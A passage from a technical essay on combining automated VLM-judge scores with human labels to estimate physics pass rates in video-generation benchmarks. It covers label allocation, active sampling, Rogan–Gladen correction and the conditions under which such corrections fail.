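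If a benchmark publishes a score for each law, it makes sense to label more clips for the laws on which the proxy correlates less with human scores. Suppose there are 300 labeled clips for three laws on which the proxy's correlations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, with pass rates near 50% and plenty of unlabeled clips. An equal split gives intervals of ±5.9, ±7.8 and ±9.6 points. Dividing the clips in proportion to 1 − ρ² gives 55, 98 and 147 clips, and an interval of ±7.9 points for every law. If only the overall average matters, the best split is 76, 101 and 123, which lowers the variance of that average by less than 4% compared with an equal split.

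The builder should also estimate the correction separately for each law, because an automated judge may be lenient about reflections and strict about collisions. In simulations from *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), separate corrections clearly narrowed the confidence intervals when the automated judge's errors differed between groups, and made little difference when they didn't.

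Sending uncertain clips to people is a riskier use of the proxy. In Zrnic and Candès's *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), a clip is more likely to go to a rater if the model is unsure about it. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method weights each labeled clip's error by the inverse of its chance of selection. A clip with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times, so among 1,000 clips, one confident mistake that gets labeled can move the estimated pass rate by two percentage points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that the estimates become very noisy when the uncertainty scores are poor, and proposes a more cautious version of the method.

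Liu and colleagues gave more human labels to the bins where the judge's scores implied more variation. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% fall to a 71.7% rise. The worst result came from an overconfident judge. Its scores implied near certainty about the top bin, so that bin got five labels instead of 25, although people accepted only 77% of the answers in it. VLM judges of video could lead to the same error, since PVBench's judge gave most clips full marks. Labeling the same share of every bin is the safer default until a pilot shows that the judge's uncertainty predicts variation in the human labels.

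### Fresh labels for each new generator

A correction measured on one generator may be wrong for the next. According to Merad and colleagues, the assumption that users violate most often is that the labeled and unlabeled sets match, typically because they collected the labels earlier. A video benchmark would have this problem if it used human labels of Kling 2.0 videos to correct automated scores for Kling 2.5.

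The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, seems to offer a way to reuse old labels. It needs only the proxy's two error rates. In the 1,000-clip example, the proxy passes 85% of the clips that people pass and fails 77% of those that people fail, so

pass rate = (0.53 + 0.767 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.767 − 1) = 0.48.

The 95% interval is about ±14 points, wider than the ±9.6 from the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. But Rogan–Gladen allows the labeled clips to have a different pass rate from the new ones, as long as the error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls the assumption behind its bias-corrected estimate mild and realistic.

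Reusing old error rates is less safe for comparing video generators. Suppose a new generator has sharper pictures, and the proxy now passes 35% of its faulty clips instead of 23%. If people would pass 40% of its clips, the old error rates give an estimate of 51%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the key risk of sharing one labeled set between models. Labeling clips from the new generator avoids the problem, and at VideoPhy-2's rates, having three raters label each of 100 clips costs only $76.

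### When the correction fails

The sample has to be random, or drawn with known probabilities that the estimate accounts for. Suppose the builder of the 1,000-clip benchmark labels 100 clips that the proxy failed, to check whether the proxy was too harsh. People pass about 12% of them, which makes the correction +12 points. The proxy's average on the remaining 900 clips is 58%, so the estimate is 70% instead of about 43%. Labeling the most interesting clips, or leaving out those that raters find hard to judge, can cause similar bias.

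The proxy must also be independent of the labels that correct it. If a judge is trained on the 100 labeled clips until it reproduces every verdict, its error on those clips is zero, so the correction is zero and the method returns the judge's uncorrected average with a very narrow interval. Choosing a threshold or a prompt wording on the same labels causes a milder version of this problem. A builder can set some labels aside for tuning, or use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains several versions of the proxy, each without one part of the labels, and corrects each version on the part left out of its training.

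Small samples are a problem even if both conditions hold, because the builder has to estimate λ as well as the average. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that one form of the tuned correction helps only when the proxy's correlation with the human scores exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of labeled clips. That threshold is 0.14 for 100 clips, 0.34 for 21 clips for a law, and 0.82 for the seven that T2VPhysBench describes. Few proxies reach 0.82. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels in every group that gets its own correction, and resampling methods for smaller groups. For twelve laws, 50 labels each would mean 600 labeled clips per generator.

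The correction also moves the estimate towards the raters' average, including any mistakes the raters share. If most people pass the 60% pool clip, the corrected score will count it as a pass, even if the proxy correctly measured the missing momentum. For laws that predict a number, the labels should therefore come from a careful method such as frame counting. One rater can do that for 100 clips in a little over eight hours, and the proxy can score the rest.
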